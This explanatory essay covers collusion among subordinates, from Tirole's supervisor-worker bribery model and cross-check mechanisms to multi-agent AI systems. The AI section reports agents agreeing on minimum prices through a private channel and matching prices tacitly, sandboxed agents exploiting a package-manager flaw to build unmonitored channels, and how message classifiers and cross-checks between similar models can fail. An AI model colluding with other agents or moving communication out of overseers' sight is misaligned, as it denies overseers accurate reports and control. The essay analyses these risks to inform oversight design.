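# Collusion among subordinates: what links between workers cost the overseer, in organizations and in AI systems

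## Overseers, workers and the links between workers

Collusion among subordinates is an agreement between people, or between AI systems, to give their shared overseer a false picture of what they know or did. The overseer is the person or system that assigns the work and judges it from reports and outputs. A worker is a subordinate, human or AI, who does a task and knows more about it than the overseer does. Economists call the overseer the principal and the workers agents. "Worker" is less confusing here because AI developers use "agent" to mean a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools.

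Suppose a factory manager has two inspectors who examine the same batch of parts. The manager can't re-examine every part, but can ask each inspector separately how many were faulty and compare the answers. This comparison, called a cross-check, works because an inspector who skipped the job doesn't know what number the other will give. If the inspectors can talk before they report, one may notice a worn gauge and warn the other, which improves both counts. But they may also agree on a number without doing the inspection. Their conversation is an example of a lateral link, a channel between workers of the same rank that does not pass through the overseer. The manager can't easily let the inspectors help each other through such a link without risking that they use it to coordinate false reports.

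### Why organizations add lateral links

The standard account of why organizations want links between workers comes from the organization theorist Jay Galbraith, whose *Organization Design* (1974) ties the form of an organization to the uncertainty of its tasks. It builds on Herbert Simon's point that people can attend to only so much. A hierarchy handles recurring cases with rules that tell workers in advance what to do. When a case falls outside the rules, the worker refers it to a superior who oversees everyone affected, and the superior decides. Uncertain tasks produce many such exceptions, which all go to the same few people. Past some volume, those people decide late or badly.

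Galbraith saw two solutions. An organization can reduce the number of exceptions, either by allowing slack (longer deadlines, bigger stocks) or by giving each unit everything it needs to finish its own product. Or it can handle more exceptions, with better information systems running up the hierarchy or with lateral relations, which move decisions down to the people who already have the facts. Lateral relations take several forms, each requiring more resources than the last. The least demanding is direct contact, where two managers with a shared problem talk. If two departments need to talk constantly, a liaison role makes one person responsible for carrying information between them. A task force brings together members of several departments until they have solved a particular problem. The most demanding is the matrix, in which a worker answers to two superiors at once, such as the head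 of engineering and the head of a product.

Daft and Lengel (1986), who credit Galbraith with starting this line of reasoning, added that managers often lack clarity more than they lack data. That strengthens the case for letting people talk, because in conversation they can work out what a question means as well as answer it.

A direct link between workers can save messages. In a small hierarchy, one overseer has two team leaders, and each leader has two workers. Ana and Ben are in one team, and Cleo and Dev are in the other. If Ana needs a fact that Cleo has, her question goes through her own leader, the overseer and Cleo's leader before it reaches Cleo. That takes four messages, and the answer takes four more. With a direct link between Ana and Cleo, the whole exchange takes two.

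If each of the six possible pairs of workers has one such exchange a day, the hierarchy carries 40 messages, four for each of the two pairs inside a team and eight for each of the four pairs across teams. Direct links carry 12, and they reduce the number of messages the overseer reads and forwards each day from eight to none. Without direct links, doubling the workers to four in each team would quadruple the overseer's load to 32 messages a day.

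Each of those eight messages also gave the overseer a chance to notice something. An overseer who relays a question can ask why Ana wants to know, or hold the message back. Once the workers are linked, the overseer learns of the exchange only if someone mentions it.

*Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), a survey of the economic theory, puts the same trade-off in terms of assumptions. A fully centralized organization, where each worker just reports to the centre and awaits instructions, does at least as well as any that delegates decisions when four conditions hold: communication and information processing are costless, complicated contracts are costless, the overseer can commit to a scheme in advance, and the workers do not collude. The first condition fails for Galbraith's overloaded managers, which is why real organizations add links. Whether those links end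 up harming the organization depends a good deal on whether the workers collude.

### Side agreements

Economists usually model collusion as a side agreement among subordinates that the overseer does not see. In the models that Mookherjee reviews, the agreement lets workers coordinate what they report and shift payments or production among themselves. Most of these models also assume that the parties will keep their word. This is a strong assumption, because workers cannot go to court to enforce a promise to lie. In practice, the agreement has to rest on money up front, favours, reputation or a shared goal.

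Horizontal collusion is coordination between workers of the same rank against the overseer's interest. The two inspectors with their invented number are an example. Baldenius and Glover analyse another, in which workers share a bonus pool. The size of the pool depends on measured performance, and workers whom the overseer judges to have made the same effort get the same share. Workers who repeatedly work together under such a scheme can collude without a contract or payments to each other, because they expect to work together again. Depending on how their efforts combine, they either all take it easy in every period or take turns doing so.

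In vertical collusion, a supervisor and a worker act together against the overseer above both. Jean Tirole modelled a case of this in 1986, in which the worker bribes the supervisor to hide what the supervisor saw. A supervisor and a worker have to talk anyway, so cutting every channel between workers of equal rank does nothing to prevent vertical collusion.

### AI workers under an orchestrating model

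AI developers have built the same tree-shaped hierarchy in software. One model, the orchestrator, splits a task among sub-agents, which each work in a separate context (the text a model can read as it works). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the AI company's own research product, which has a typical design. A lead agent plans the search and starts several sub-agents in parallel, and each sends back condensed findings. On an internal test, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat.

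The sub-agents in that system could not coordinate with one another, and Anthropic lists the resulting bottlenecks among the system's problems. When the lead gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead write more detailed instructions. This is the problem Galbraith described, in which workers who can't sort out an overlap among themselves need more attention from their overseer.

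What the overseer sees depends on the arrangement. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an ordinary sub-agent's intermediate steps stay in its own context, and Anthropic specifies that only the final message returns to the parent. An orchestrator with isolated sub-agents can therefore compare their separate reports, but it sees very little of the work behind them.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a second arrangement, experimental and off by default, in which the workers are linked. These "teammates" message each other by name through mailbox files and can claim work from a shared task list. The lead automatically receives each teammate's final answer. Messages between teammates go to their recipients, and a human user can follow them by opening the transcripts, though a large team produces a lot to read. In one operating mode, an automatic classifier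 reviews every message before delivery and can block it. This restores some of the oversight the human lost when messages were no longer relayed, and it takes much less effort than it would in a factory, but the classifier can assess only what is evident in the text.

Shared forums and shared files are also links between workers. A forum leaves a record that the overseer can read in one place. Files are harder to monitor because a note from one worker to another may appear amid ordinary work. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three agents received conflicting orders about the same program, and none knew at first that the others existed. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, they arranged a truce through text files and notes attached to code changes. Workers could presumably also communicate through a memory that several of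 them can write to.

The overseer does not always choose the links between workers. When agent teams are switched on, a sub-agent that Claude names launches as a teammate, so Anthropic warns that a team can form without the user asking for one. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which sandboxed agents exploited a flaw in a package manager to build their own unmonitored channels.

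The lead also works for the user, so both forms of collusion have AI counterparts. Two teammates might mislead the lead, or the lead and a teammate might mislead the user.

Links between AI workers are less clearly worth the overhead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams that had only an orchestrator with hybrid teams that also let workers talk to each other. Coordination overhead was 285% in the orchestrator-only teams and 515% in the hybrid teams, with no significant difference in performance. The messages saved in the tree above were ones that workers needed to send, but language models with an open channel may send many that they don't need.

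### Cooperation, shared error and tacit coordination

Much of what workers do together is what the overseer wants. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. The agents, which ran Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the forum's advantage, because about half of the 266 flaws were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Inside those parts, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But the two sets had only 12 flaws in common, and the agents on the forum built their own tools and specialized.

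*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion as undesirable cooperation, a failure separate from conflict and miscoordination. Collusion uses the same skills as the search for security flaws, but with a different aim. Rose and colleagues add the element of concealment in their account of secret collusion, where agents coordinate to steer outcomes, suppress information or undermine oversight without the transcripts showing it. A rough practical test is whether the workers' plan would still work if the overseer read it.

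Workers can also agree on something false because they all honestly believe it. This matters more for AI than for people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

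If two workers each report yes or no and are each wrong with probability p, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. When each is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2, which is in the human range, and 7.9% at 0.77. At 0.77, the second report catches only about a fifth of the first worker's errors. Forecast errors vary in size, while these reports are either right or wrong, so the 7.9% is only a rough guide. Still, a cross-check between similar models is much weaker than it looks, even if they have never communicated.

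More capable models probably won't fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated among individually accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. Teams also often run on a single model. In Claude Code, for example, teammates use the lead's model unless someone specifies another.

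Tacit coordination is closer to collusion. Workers coordinate without exchanging messages, and the resulting behaviour serves them. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game, each with the same costs and each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. The game has no overseer, so the victims would be customers, and the board is arguably a kind of link.

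Identical behaviour alone doesn't show even tacit coordination. In another of the company's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". They had nothing to gain from choosing the same name, but they were running on the same model and had started at the same moment.

### What a link adds

To measure the effect of a link, it makes sense to compare linked workers with the same workers in isolation, where they cannot communicate while they work or report. Let D₁ be the share of tasks on which linked workers jointly submit a report they know to be false, and D₀ the share for the same workers on the same tasks in isolation. The deception that the link causes is D₁ − D₀. Attributing all of D₁ to the link would overstate its effect, because tacit coordination can make D₀ larger than zero.

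Counting every matching false report as deception would also mislead, because links between workers affect honest errors too. A colleague can correct a mistake or pass it on. To measure deception, an experimenter has to know what each worker knew when reporting, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but hard to establish from a company's records.

Paying workers more for honest reports and inspecting more of their work both cost money, and isolating workers brings back the relaying of messages and the duplicated effort that links avoid. A link is worth having if the messages and mistakes it saves outweigh the extra deception it allows plus whatever the overseer spends to limit that deception. To judge this, the overseer needs to know how much more joint deception the workers could manage with the link than without it.

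## Collusion between a supervisor and a worker: Tirole's model

An overseer who has no time to watch the work can hire a supervisor to do it. In earlier economic models, the supervisor might be lazy but never lied. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), for example, worked out what wages would make supervisors watch closely. Mookherjee explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies* (2009) that they assumed supervisors would then report what they saw. Tirole dropped that assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). If a supervisor finds out something that would cost the worker money, the worker may pay the supervisor not to report it.

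### Open rewards and hidden transfers

The model has an overseer at the top, a supervisor in the middle and a worker at the bottom. The worker chooses how much effort to make, which the overseer cannot see. The supervisor produces nothing, but learns something about the worker's effort or circumstances and reports to the overseer. All three see the report and some outcome of the work, so the overseer can base pay only on these. The worker and the supervisor both dislike risk to their income.

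Tirole's example is a production engineer who samples a worker's pieces and counts the faulty ones. The overseer sees only that the pieces have arrived. The engineer can leave faults out of the report but may not be able to invent any, because the worker would challenge them.

Suppose all rewards are open, meaning that everyone involved knows who pays whom and for what. The overseer can then pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer earns the same whatever the count, so they have no reason to lie. A fixed wage is also the cheapest to offer, because the engineer dislikes risk. The overseer pays the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. The overseer learns as much as if they had sampled the pieces themselves, and pays only the engineer's wage for that information.

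Hidden transfers, things of value that pass between the supervisor and the worker, ruin this arrangement when the overseer cannot see them or cannot prove they are part of a deal. The engineer on a fixed wage was honest only because there was nothing to gain from lying. But the worker loses pay for reported faults and so has a reason to bribe the engineer to leave them out. The engineer loses nothing by doing so, so even a small bribe makes both better off.

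Paying the engineer for each fault reported also fails in this example. The engineer and the worker can share whatever the overseer pays them, so a bounty on faults gives them a joint reason to produce faulty pieces. The worker stops trying, the engineer truthfully reports the faults, and they split the bounty. Tirole showed that under any pay schedule based on the report, the best side agreement for the engineer and the worker has the worker making as little effort as possible, so the overseer gains nothing by hiring the engineer.

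Tirole calls this an extreme case. It depends on the overseer seeing only delivery. An overseer who later learns something about quality, for instance from customers' complaints, can tie the engineer's pay to it, which gives the engineer a reason to press the worker on quality.

### The published model

In the article he published in 1986, Tirole made the supervisor's information more precise. Mookherjee sets out the model as follows. The worker's revenue is θ + a, where θ is productivity, which can be high or low, and a is effort. The worker knows θ before choosing a. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of θ and sometimes finds nothing, but never sees effort. The supervisor can withhold proof but cannot forge it. That leaves four possible states:

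| State | Productivity | What the supervisor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Proof that it is low |
| 2 | Low | Nothing |
| 3 | High | Nothing |
| 4 | High | Proof that it is high |

Without a supervisor, a worker with high productivity can pretend that it is low. If Δ is the difference between the two levels, the worker can produce the revenue expected of a low-productivity worker with Δ less effort. To prevent this, the overseer has to pay the high-productivity worker an information rent, which is extra pay the worker gets because the overseer does not know the worker's productivity. If v(a) is the amount of money that would compensate the worker for effort a, and a₂ is the effort required in state 2, the rent is v(a₂) − v(a₂ − Δ). An honest supervisor with proof of high productivity saves the overseer this sum, so it is also what the worker would pay to keep the proof hidden.

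Tirole assumed that the supervisor and the worker both know what proof exists, that they can pay each other without loss and that they keep their word. They therefore act like one person who collects both incomes. Write S for the supervisor's pay, W for the worker's pay and J for their joint payoff, S + W − v(a), with a number for the state. The two have no reason to collude if three conditions hold:

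- J₄ ≥ J₃, so they gain nothing by hiding proof of high productivity.
- J₁ ≥ J₂, so they gain nothing by hiding proof of low productivity.
- J₃ ≥ S₂ + W₂ − v(a₂ − Δ), so when the supervisor has found nothing, they gain nothing if the worker pretends that productivity is low.

The worker must also have no reason to pretend when acting alone, which requires W₃ − v(a₃) ≥ W₂ − v(a₂ − Δ).

A reward scheme is collusion-proof if no group of subordinates can gain by making a false report together. Tirole could look for the best scheme among collusion-proof ones alone. If the supervisor and worker would subvert a scheme, they would end up with a certain level of effort and a certain division of the money, and the overseer could have written both into the contract from the start.

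The condition on hiding proof of high productivity is the one that lowers the overseer's profit. The worker collects the rent in state 3 but would lose it in state 4 if the supervisor revealed the proof, so the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor to hide it. The overseer can offset the bribe by paying the supervisor a reward for revealing the proof, but then the supervisor's income depends on the luck of finding any, and a supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The overseer can also require less effort from low-productivity workers, which shrinks the rent and leaves less to bribe with, but then less work gets done. The best scheme combines the reward with the lower effort requirement.

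Proof of low productivity causes no such difficulty because the worker wants the overseer to see it. Mookherjee notes that this makes the supervisor partly the worker's advocate. An overseer gains from hiring even a supervisor who can't bear any risk, if the supervisor's pay is low enough.

However, Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that the possibility of collusion adds no cost when the supervisor monitors the worker's effort and cannot forge evidence. A plausible reason is that the overseer can pay for proof of effort, which nobody wants to hide.

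*Supervisory Efficiency, Collusion, and Contract Design* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2018) studies a supervisor who gets a noisy signal of how hard two workers tried. Under certain conditions, the overseer does better by tolerating collusion than by deterring it, because collusion helps to correct wrong signals.

### What the possibility of a bribe costs

Suppose that a job costs the worker either 10 or 20, with even odds, and only the worker knows which. To be sure of getting the job done, the overseer has to pay 20, so a worker whose cost is 10 keeps the other 10 as an information rent. Paying 20 makes sense if the job is worth more than 30 to the overseer. If it's worth less, the overseer does better to offer 10 and go without half the time.

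The overseer now adds a supervisor, who for simplicity works for free. When the cost is low, the supervisor finds proof of it 60% of the time. When the cost is high, there is no proof to find, so the supervisor finds proof on 30% of all jobs. If the supervisor is honest, the overseer pays 10 for those jobs and 20 for the rest, an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17.

The worker would give up to 10 to keep the proof hidden. But a bribe may be worth less to the supervisor than it costs the worker, particularly if it takes the form of favours. If half the value is lost, the supervisor can get at most 5 for hiding the proof, so a reward of 5 for revealing it is just enough to prevent the deal. The overseer's average payment is then 0.3 × (10 + 5) + 0.7 × 20 = 18.5. The reward prevents the bribe, but it takes half of what the supervisor would otherwise have saved the overseer.

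If bribes reach the supervisor at full value, the reward has to be 10. The overseer then pays 20 for every job, as before, so the supervisor saves the overseer nothing. In general, the average payment is 17 + 3k, where k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor.

These figures are for a supervisor who never has to pay the overseer anything. If the supervisor instead takes over the whole job for a flat price of 17 and pays the worker out of it, the supervisor gains 7 on the 30% of jobs where proof turns up and loses 3 on the others, which averages out to zero. Hiding the proof would then only hurt the supervisor, and the overseer again pays 17, even if no money is lost when a bribe is passed.

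Tirole allowed one exception. If the outcome is measured in money and captures everything the overseer cares about, and the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the supervisor can bear the whole result while the overseer takes a fixed income. Mookherjee describes this as selling the firm to the supervisor. Because the overseer's income is fixed, the supervisor and worker can't gain by deceiving the overseer. Tirole thought few real supervisors fit this description, and it's hard to disagree, since a foreman can't absorb a factory's losses.

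In the worked example, the supervisor earns 1.5 on average from rewards when half of a bribe's value disappears. Tirole's supervisor makes no such gain, because an overseer who anticipates collusion can offer lower pay in the other states. The overseer still loses, because it has to compensate for risk and gets less effort.

### Favours instead of money

Most of the transfers Tirole had in mind were non-monetary. Cash is easy to recognize as a bribe. A doctoral student who pays an adviser is in trouble if anyone finds out, but in some countries it is customary for students to do research for their advisers. Workers can do their foreman a favour by not striking, by not complaining to the foreman's superiors, or by blaming higher management when things go wrong. Defence contractors give jobs to the officials they have dealt with. Even an overseer who sees such a transfer may be unable to act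 on it, since the contractor can always say it hired the official for their great talent.

Favours also go the other way, as promotions, good grades and renewed contracts. Tirole thought the two sides keep these bargains mostly because they expect to deal with each other again.

The overseer could also try to build a long relationship with the supervisor, but Tirole thought the worker usually has the advantage. The worker knows how hard they worked, so they can tell whether the supervisor covered for them. The overseer sees a report of few faulty pieces and can't tell whether the supervisor is loyal or bribed. Senior people also tend to move on sooner, so the supervisor can expect to spend longer with the worker than with the overseer.

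For evidence, Tirole drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their employees and were poor sources of information about their own shops. This fits the theory, but a foreman might side with employees out of sympathy, without getting anything in return. Tirole also argued that observed collusion understates the problem because organizations already arrange themselves to prevent it. He may well be right, but this argument makes the theory hard to refute, since an organization with no visible collusion fits it as well as one with plenty.

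### Shorter relationships, smaller rewards and more rules

If repetition enforces side agreements, the overseer should keep relationships between supervisors and workers short. Tirole saw this in companies that push managers to change jobs internally, and in the French corps of civil servants who move between organizations and have secure careers outside any one of them. Consultants are expensive and often have limited access to information, but they soon leave, so the people they report on have little to offer them. Experimenters have since tested rotation with people in the laboratory.

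Rotation has a drawback, because an overseer who watches the same people for longer can judge them better. Economists before Tirole had mostly praised long relationships for this reason. Tirole's theory implies that as a relationship lasts longer, the supervisor may know more but share less of that knowledge with the overseer.

The overseer can also limit what a supervisor can give away. When a supervisor can award bonuses freely, the whole team gains from generous reports. If the total is fixed, as in grading on a curve, more for one worker means less for another, so the team as a whole gains nothing. As Tirole pointed out, the supervisor can still favour a few workers at the others' expense.

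Another response to collusion is to make supervisors follow rules instead of using their judgement. A foreman may then have no authority to excuse an absence, even when the worker is known to have a good reason. Tirole explained much of bureaucracy by the fact that higher levels can easily check whether a foreman followed a rule, but not whether the foreman used discretion honestly. The drawback is that the organization ignores things its supervisors know.

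Overseers can also inspect the work themselves or bring in someone from outside. Mookherjee mentions Kofman and Lawarrée's extension of Tirole's model, in which external auditors check the reports of internal auditors who may be colluding with workers. Tirole was not fully confident in such watchers, since police forces that oversee other police have not solved every problem.

### When the supervisor can lie

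Economists call proof "hard information" if the supervisor can hide it but not forge it, and call a report "soft information" if the supervisor can make it up. Many real reports are soft, such as a manager's opinion that an employee is talented. In the worked example, if reports were soft, the supervisor could collect the reward of 5 for revealing a low cost by reporting a low cost for every job. The overseer would then offer 10 even to workers whose costs are 20, and they would refuse.

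Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, worked out when soft reports still have value. In their model the worker has high or low costs, and both the supervisor and the worker see a signal about which is more likely. If the signal reveals the cost exactly, the supervisor's reports are worthless, because the two have no secrets from each other and choose whichever report brings in the most money. The reports have value when the signal leaves the supervisor unsure, because the supervisor and the worker then have trouble agreeing on a deal.

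Suppose the signal suggests low costs. The overseer pays the supervisor for reporting this if the worker's costs turn out to be low, and deducts money if they turn out to be high. The supervisor would like to avoid the deduction by reporting the opposite signal whenever the worker claims high costs, but has to make that arrangement before learning the worker's costs. Because the overseer orders more from a high-cost worker when the reported signal suggests high costs, the arrangement makes it more attractive for a low-cost worker to pose as a high-cost one. The supervisor then has to pay a low-cost worker more to tell the truth.

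If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, this extra payment cancels the gain from lying, and collusion costs the overseer nothing. A supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for the uncertainty that the rewards and deductions create. As the dislike of risk grows without limit, the value of the reports falls to zero.

An odd consequence is that the overseer does best with a moderately well-informed supervisor, because one who knows nothing is useless and one who knows everything is in effect the worker's partner. With hard information, however, even a fully informed supervisor can help the overseer. In the worked example where half of each bribe is lost, a supervisor who always found proof of low cost would lower the average payment from 18.5 to 17.5.

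Faure-Grimaud and colleagues also explained why bribes work badly, which earlier economists had mostly assumed. In their model, this happens because the supervisor doesn't know what the worker's cooperation is worth. The worked example, like the earlier work, assumes the loss: half the bribe disappears, with no account of where the value goes.

### Deals made before the supervisor looks

In the cases so far, the worker bribes the supervisor to hide evidence the supervisor has already found. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, also let the worker bribe the supervisor in advance not to monitor. They found that the overseer can ignore these advance bribes if monitoring is cheap and likely to find something. Otherwise the overseer has to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for reporting evidence and the pay for reporting none.

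The worked example shows why. Suppose looking for proof takes time and trouble worth 0.6 to the supervisor. A worker with a low cost faces a 60% chance of losing 10, so would pay up to 6 to prevent the search, of which 3 reaches the supervisor. The offer reveals that the worker's cost is low, but it isn't proof. A supervisor who refuses and looks anyway has a 60% chance of the reward of 5, which is worth 3, or 2.4 after subtracting the 0.6 for looking, so taking the 3 is better. To prevent the deal, the overseer has to raise the reward to 6, which raises the average payment from 18.5 to 18.8.

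The supervisor and the worker may also know each other before either signs a contract. Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari (2020), in *Consulting collusive experts*, let them decide together whether to accept the overseer's terms. The overseer then can't recover the supervisor's gains from collusion by charging for them in advance. The flat price of 17, for example, works only if the supervisor accepts it before looking for proof. A supervisor who already knows whether there is proof would accept the price only if there is.

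Handing the worker's contract over to such a supervisor is worse than having no supervisor. Contracting with both people and asking for the supervisor's opinion is usually still worthwhile if the overseer can adjust how much work to order, but the opinion may be worth nothing for a single indivisible job like the one in the worked example. An earlier draft, *Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2014), also reported, without giving the proof, that the supervisor is never worth hiring when there are just two cost levels and two signals. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had found soft reports valuable in that same case, so the supervisor's value depends heavily on when the supervisor and worker make their deal.

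The draft's remedy is to let the worker appeal to the overseer, which makes it safe for the overseer to let the supervisor handle the worker. In the model nobody ever appeals, but the right to appeal lets the worker refuse a bad offer from the supervisor.

In this model, the relative bargaining power of the supervisor and the worker doesn't affect how well the overseer does. But the overseer does worse if the supervisor cares about the worker's income as well as their own, which is a reason to prefer outsiders as supervisors. In an AI system, a supervisor and a worker running on the same model might share aims closely enough to collude without a bribe, though experiments would be needed to find out.

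### From supervisors to colleagues

Much of this applies to workers of equal rank, who can also trade favours over many years. The overseer still has to make sure that the group gains at least as much from telling the truth as from its best joint lie, and the group can still do less damage when its members can hide evidence but not forge it.

Tirole's supervisor has no work of their own to hide, so the worker must offer something else in return for silence. Two colleagues can keep quiet about each other's work. That exchange probably loses very little value, so the overseer is close to the worst case in the worked example, where bribes lose nothing.

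However, colleagues may find it harder to agree on a lie than a supervisor and a worker would. In the published model, the supervisor knows as much about productivity as the worker does whenever there is proof to hide, but two colleagues may each have private information about their own costs. Mookherjee points out that they then can't act as a single person, and that the lie they settle on can depend on which of them has more bargaining power. Selling the job also has no obvious equivalent among colleagues, since a worker who bought it and paid the other would become the supervisor.

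Cross-checks are also easier to use on two colleagues than on a supervisor and a worker. Faure-Grimaud et al. show that if two people have seen the same signal and cannot communicate, the overseer can learn the signal at no cost by penalizing them when their answers differ. This condition is easier to meet with two colleagues because they can often work apart, while a supervisor can hardly do the job without talking to the worker.

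## Collusion between workers who report to the same overseer

Comparing workers' reports can be useful even when the workers haven't seen the same thing, as long as their information is correlated. Two delivery drivers on neighbouring routes usually meet similar traffic, so an overseer who hears that one route was clear has reason to doubt a claim that the other was jammed. But two workers who agree on a story can make the comparison useless to the overseer and even profit from it.

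### Betting on a colleague's report

In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) showed how much an overseer can gain from correlated information when nobody colludes. They studied auctions in which the bidders know things about one another that the seller doesn't. Under certain conditions, the seller can earn as much on average as if they knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The seller does this by attaching a suitable lottery to each bid.

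The same method works for buying labour. Suppose two workers each have a job that costs them either 10 or 20, with equal probability, and their costs match 80% of the time. Each knows only their own cost. An overseer who needs both jobs done could pay each worker 20, which leaves a low-cost worker an information rent of 10. The overseer could instead pay 10 to a worker who reports a low cost, and 20 plus a bet to one who reports a high cost. The bet wins the worker 3.33 if the colleague also reports a high cost and loses them 13.33 if the colleague reports a low one.

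A high-cost worker breaks even on the bet, since 0.8 × 3.33 − 0.2 × 13.33 = 0. A low-cost worker who claims a high cost will probably face a colleague who reports a low one, and loses 0.8 × 13.33 − 0.2 × 3.33 = 10 on average, which cancels the 10 gained by lying. The overseer therefore pays only what the work costs, an average of 30 for the two jobs instead of 40.

The bet has to grow as the correlation weakens. If the costs match with probability m, the worker must stand to win 10(1 − m)/(2m − 1) or lose 10m/(2m − 1). When the costs match 55% of the time, the worker stands to win 45 or lose 55 on a job that costs at most 20. The stakes grow without limit as m approaches 50%.

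Cremer and McLean doubted that real sellers do this. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, quotes their remark that intuition and informal evidence suggest the result is counterfactual. Economists have since found several reasons why the result might fail. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that it fails if bidders dislike risk or can lose only a limited amount. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, questioned how general it is. In the worked example, anyone who expects the colleague to have a low cost must have a low cost too, so the bet singles out liars. The bet would stop working if some high-cost workers had the same expectation, perhaps because they had heard something about the colleague.

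The overseer also has to know the correlation. In a model Glover describes, a buyer must set the rules of an auction before learning how likely two suppliers' costs are to match. If that probability could be two-thirds or lower, the best rules ignore the correlation.

Collusion does more damage than any of this. If the two workers agree to report high costs every time, each collects 20 plus the 3.33 bonus for matching. The overseer then pays 46.67 for the two jobs, more than the 40 it would have paid without a cross-check. At a match rate of 55%, it pays 130. Honest high-cost workers accept the bet because of the bonus for matching reports, but colluding workers can collect that bonus whenever they like.

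### Joint lies that nobody has to arrange

Workers can sometimes settle on a joint lie without exchanging a word. Consider two workers who both know whether a job was easy or hard, with even odds. A "hard" report earns each of them a budget of 10, which only a hard job uses up, so on an easy job it is pure gain. If their reports differ, the overseer spends 30 on an audit that always finds the truth. The liar gets no budget and pays a fine of 15, and the truthful worker gets a reward of 12. On an easy job, a worker's payoffs are as follows:

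| | Colleague says "easy" | Colleague says "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker says "easy" | 0 | 12 |
| Worker says "hard" | −15 | 10 |

A worker with an easy job does better by saying "easy", whatever the colleague says. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Telling the truth is also dominant on hard jobs, so isolated workers who care only about their own pay will be honest, and the overseer never has to pay for an audit.

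Now suppose the reward is only 8. A worker who expects the colleague to say "easy" should still say "easy". But a worker who expects the colleague to say "hard" gets 10 by also saying "hard", and only 8 by saying "easy". There are two equilibria, where neither worker gains by changing only their own report: both tell the truth, or both lie. Both workers prefer the one where they lie, and they might well arrive at it without talking.

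Raising the reward from 8 to 12 removes the bad equilibrium for free, because the overseer never pays the reward when both are honest. Removing a bad equilibrium isn't always free. Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, studied managers who dislike risk and whose costs are correlated. As Glover sets out the model, the overseer's best contract pays less to a manager who claims high costs if the other claims low costs. But if both managers always claim high costs, neither has pay deducted. This is a second equilibrium, and the managers prefer it. Demski and Sappington proposed making honesty a dominant strategy for one manager, so that the other no longer has a lying colleague to match, but the overseer has to pay more to do this.

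The same thing can happen with effort. In one of Glover's examples, effort costs each manager 1, and a manager gets a bonus of 10 for succeeding when the other fails. If both work, each has a 10% chance of the bonus, which just covers the cost of effort. If both slack off, each has the same 10% chance without that cost. A manager who works while the other slacks off has a 15% chance, but the extra 5% adds only 0.5 to expected pay, less than the effort costs. To make working a dominant strategy, the overseer has to double the bonus to 20, which also doubles the expected wage bill.

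### Paying informers, and letting liars confess

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, found a way to remove Demski and Sappington's second equilibrium at no cost. The overseer offers one manager extra output levels, and this manager can signal how much the other is cheating by choosing one of them. The payments make honest reporting by both the only equilibrium, and honest managers never use the extra options.

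Glover calls this "ratting" and objects to how such schemes usually work. Typically, a manager who believes the other is cheating can gain by picking an output just below the normal one, but can always gain a little more by picking one even closer to it. Because no choice is best, joint cheating technically isn't an equilibrium, but real people would simply pick an output. Glover credits this criticism to Jackson, and it applies to most of the schemes theorists had designed by 1992.

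Glover's alternative lets a manager confess. It adds an output level between those meant for low-cost and high-cost managers, and sets the pay so that a low-cost manager prefers choosing it to posing as a high-cost one. Each manager can then expect the other either to be honest or to confess, which makes honesty the best response. The overseer can get as close as it likes to the best contract. This requires only that each manager trusts the other not to pick an option that is worse in every case. Glover and a co-author thought budget padding might work this way in practice, since a manager who asks for an easy target and then beats it has in effect confessed.

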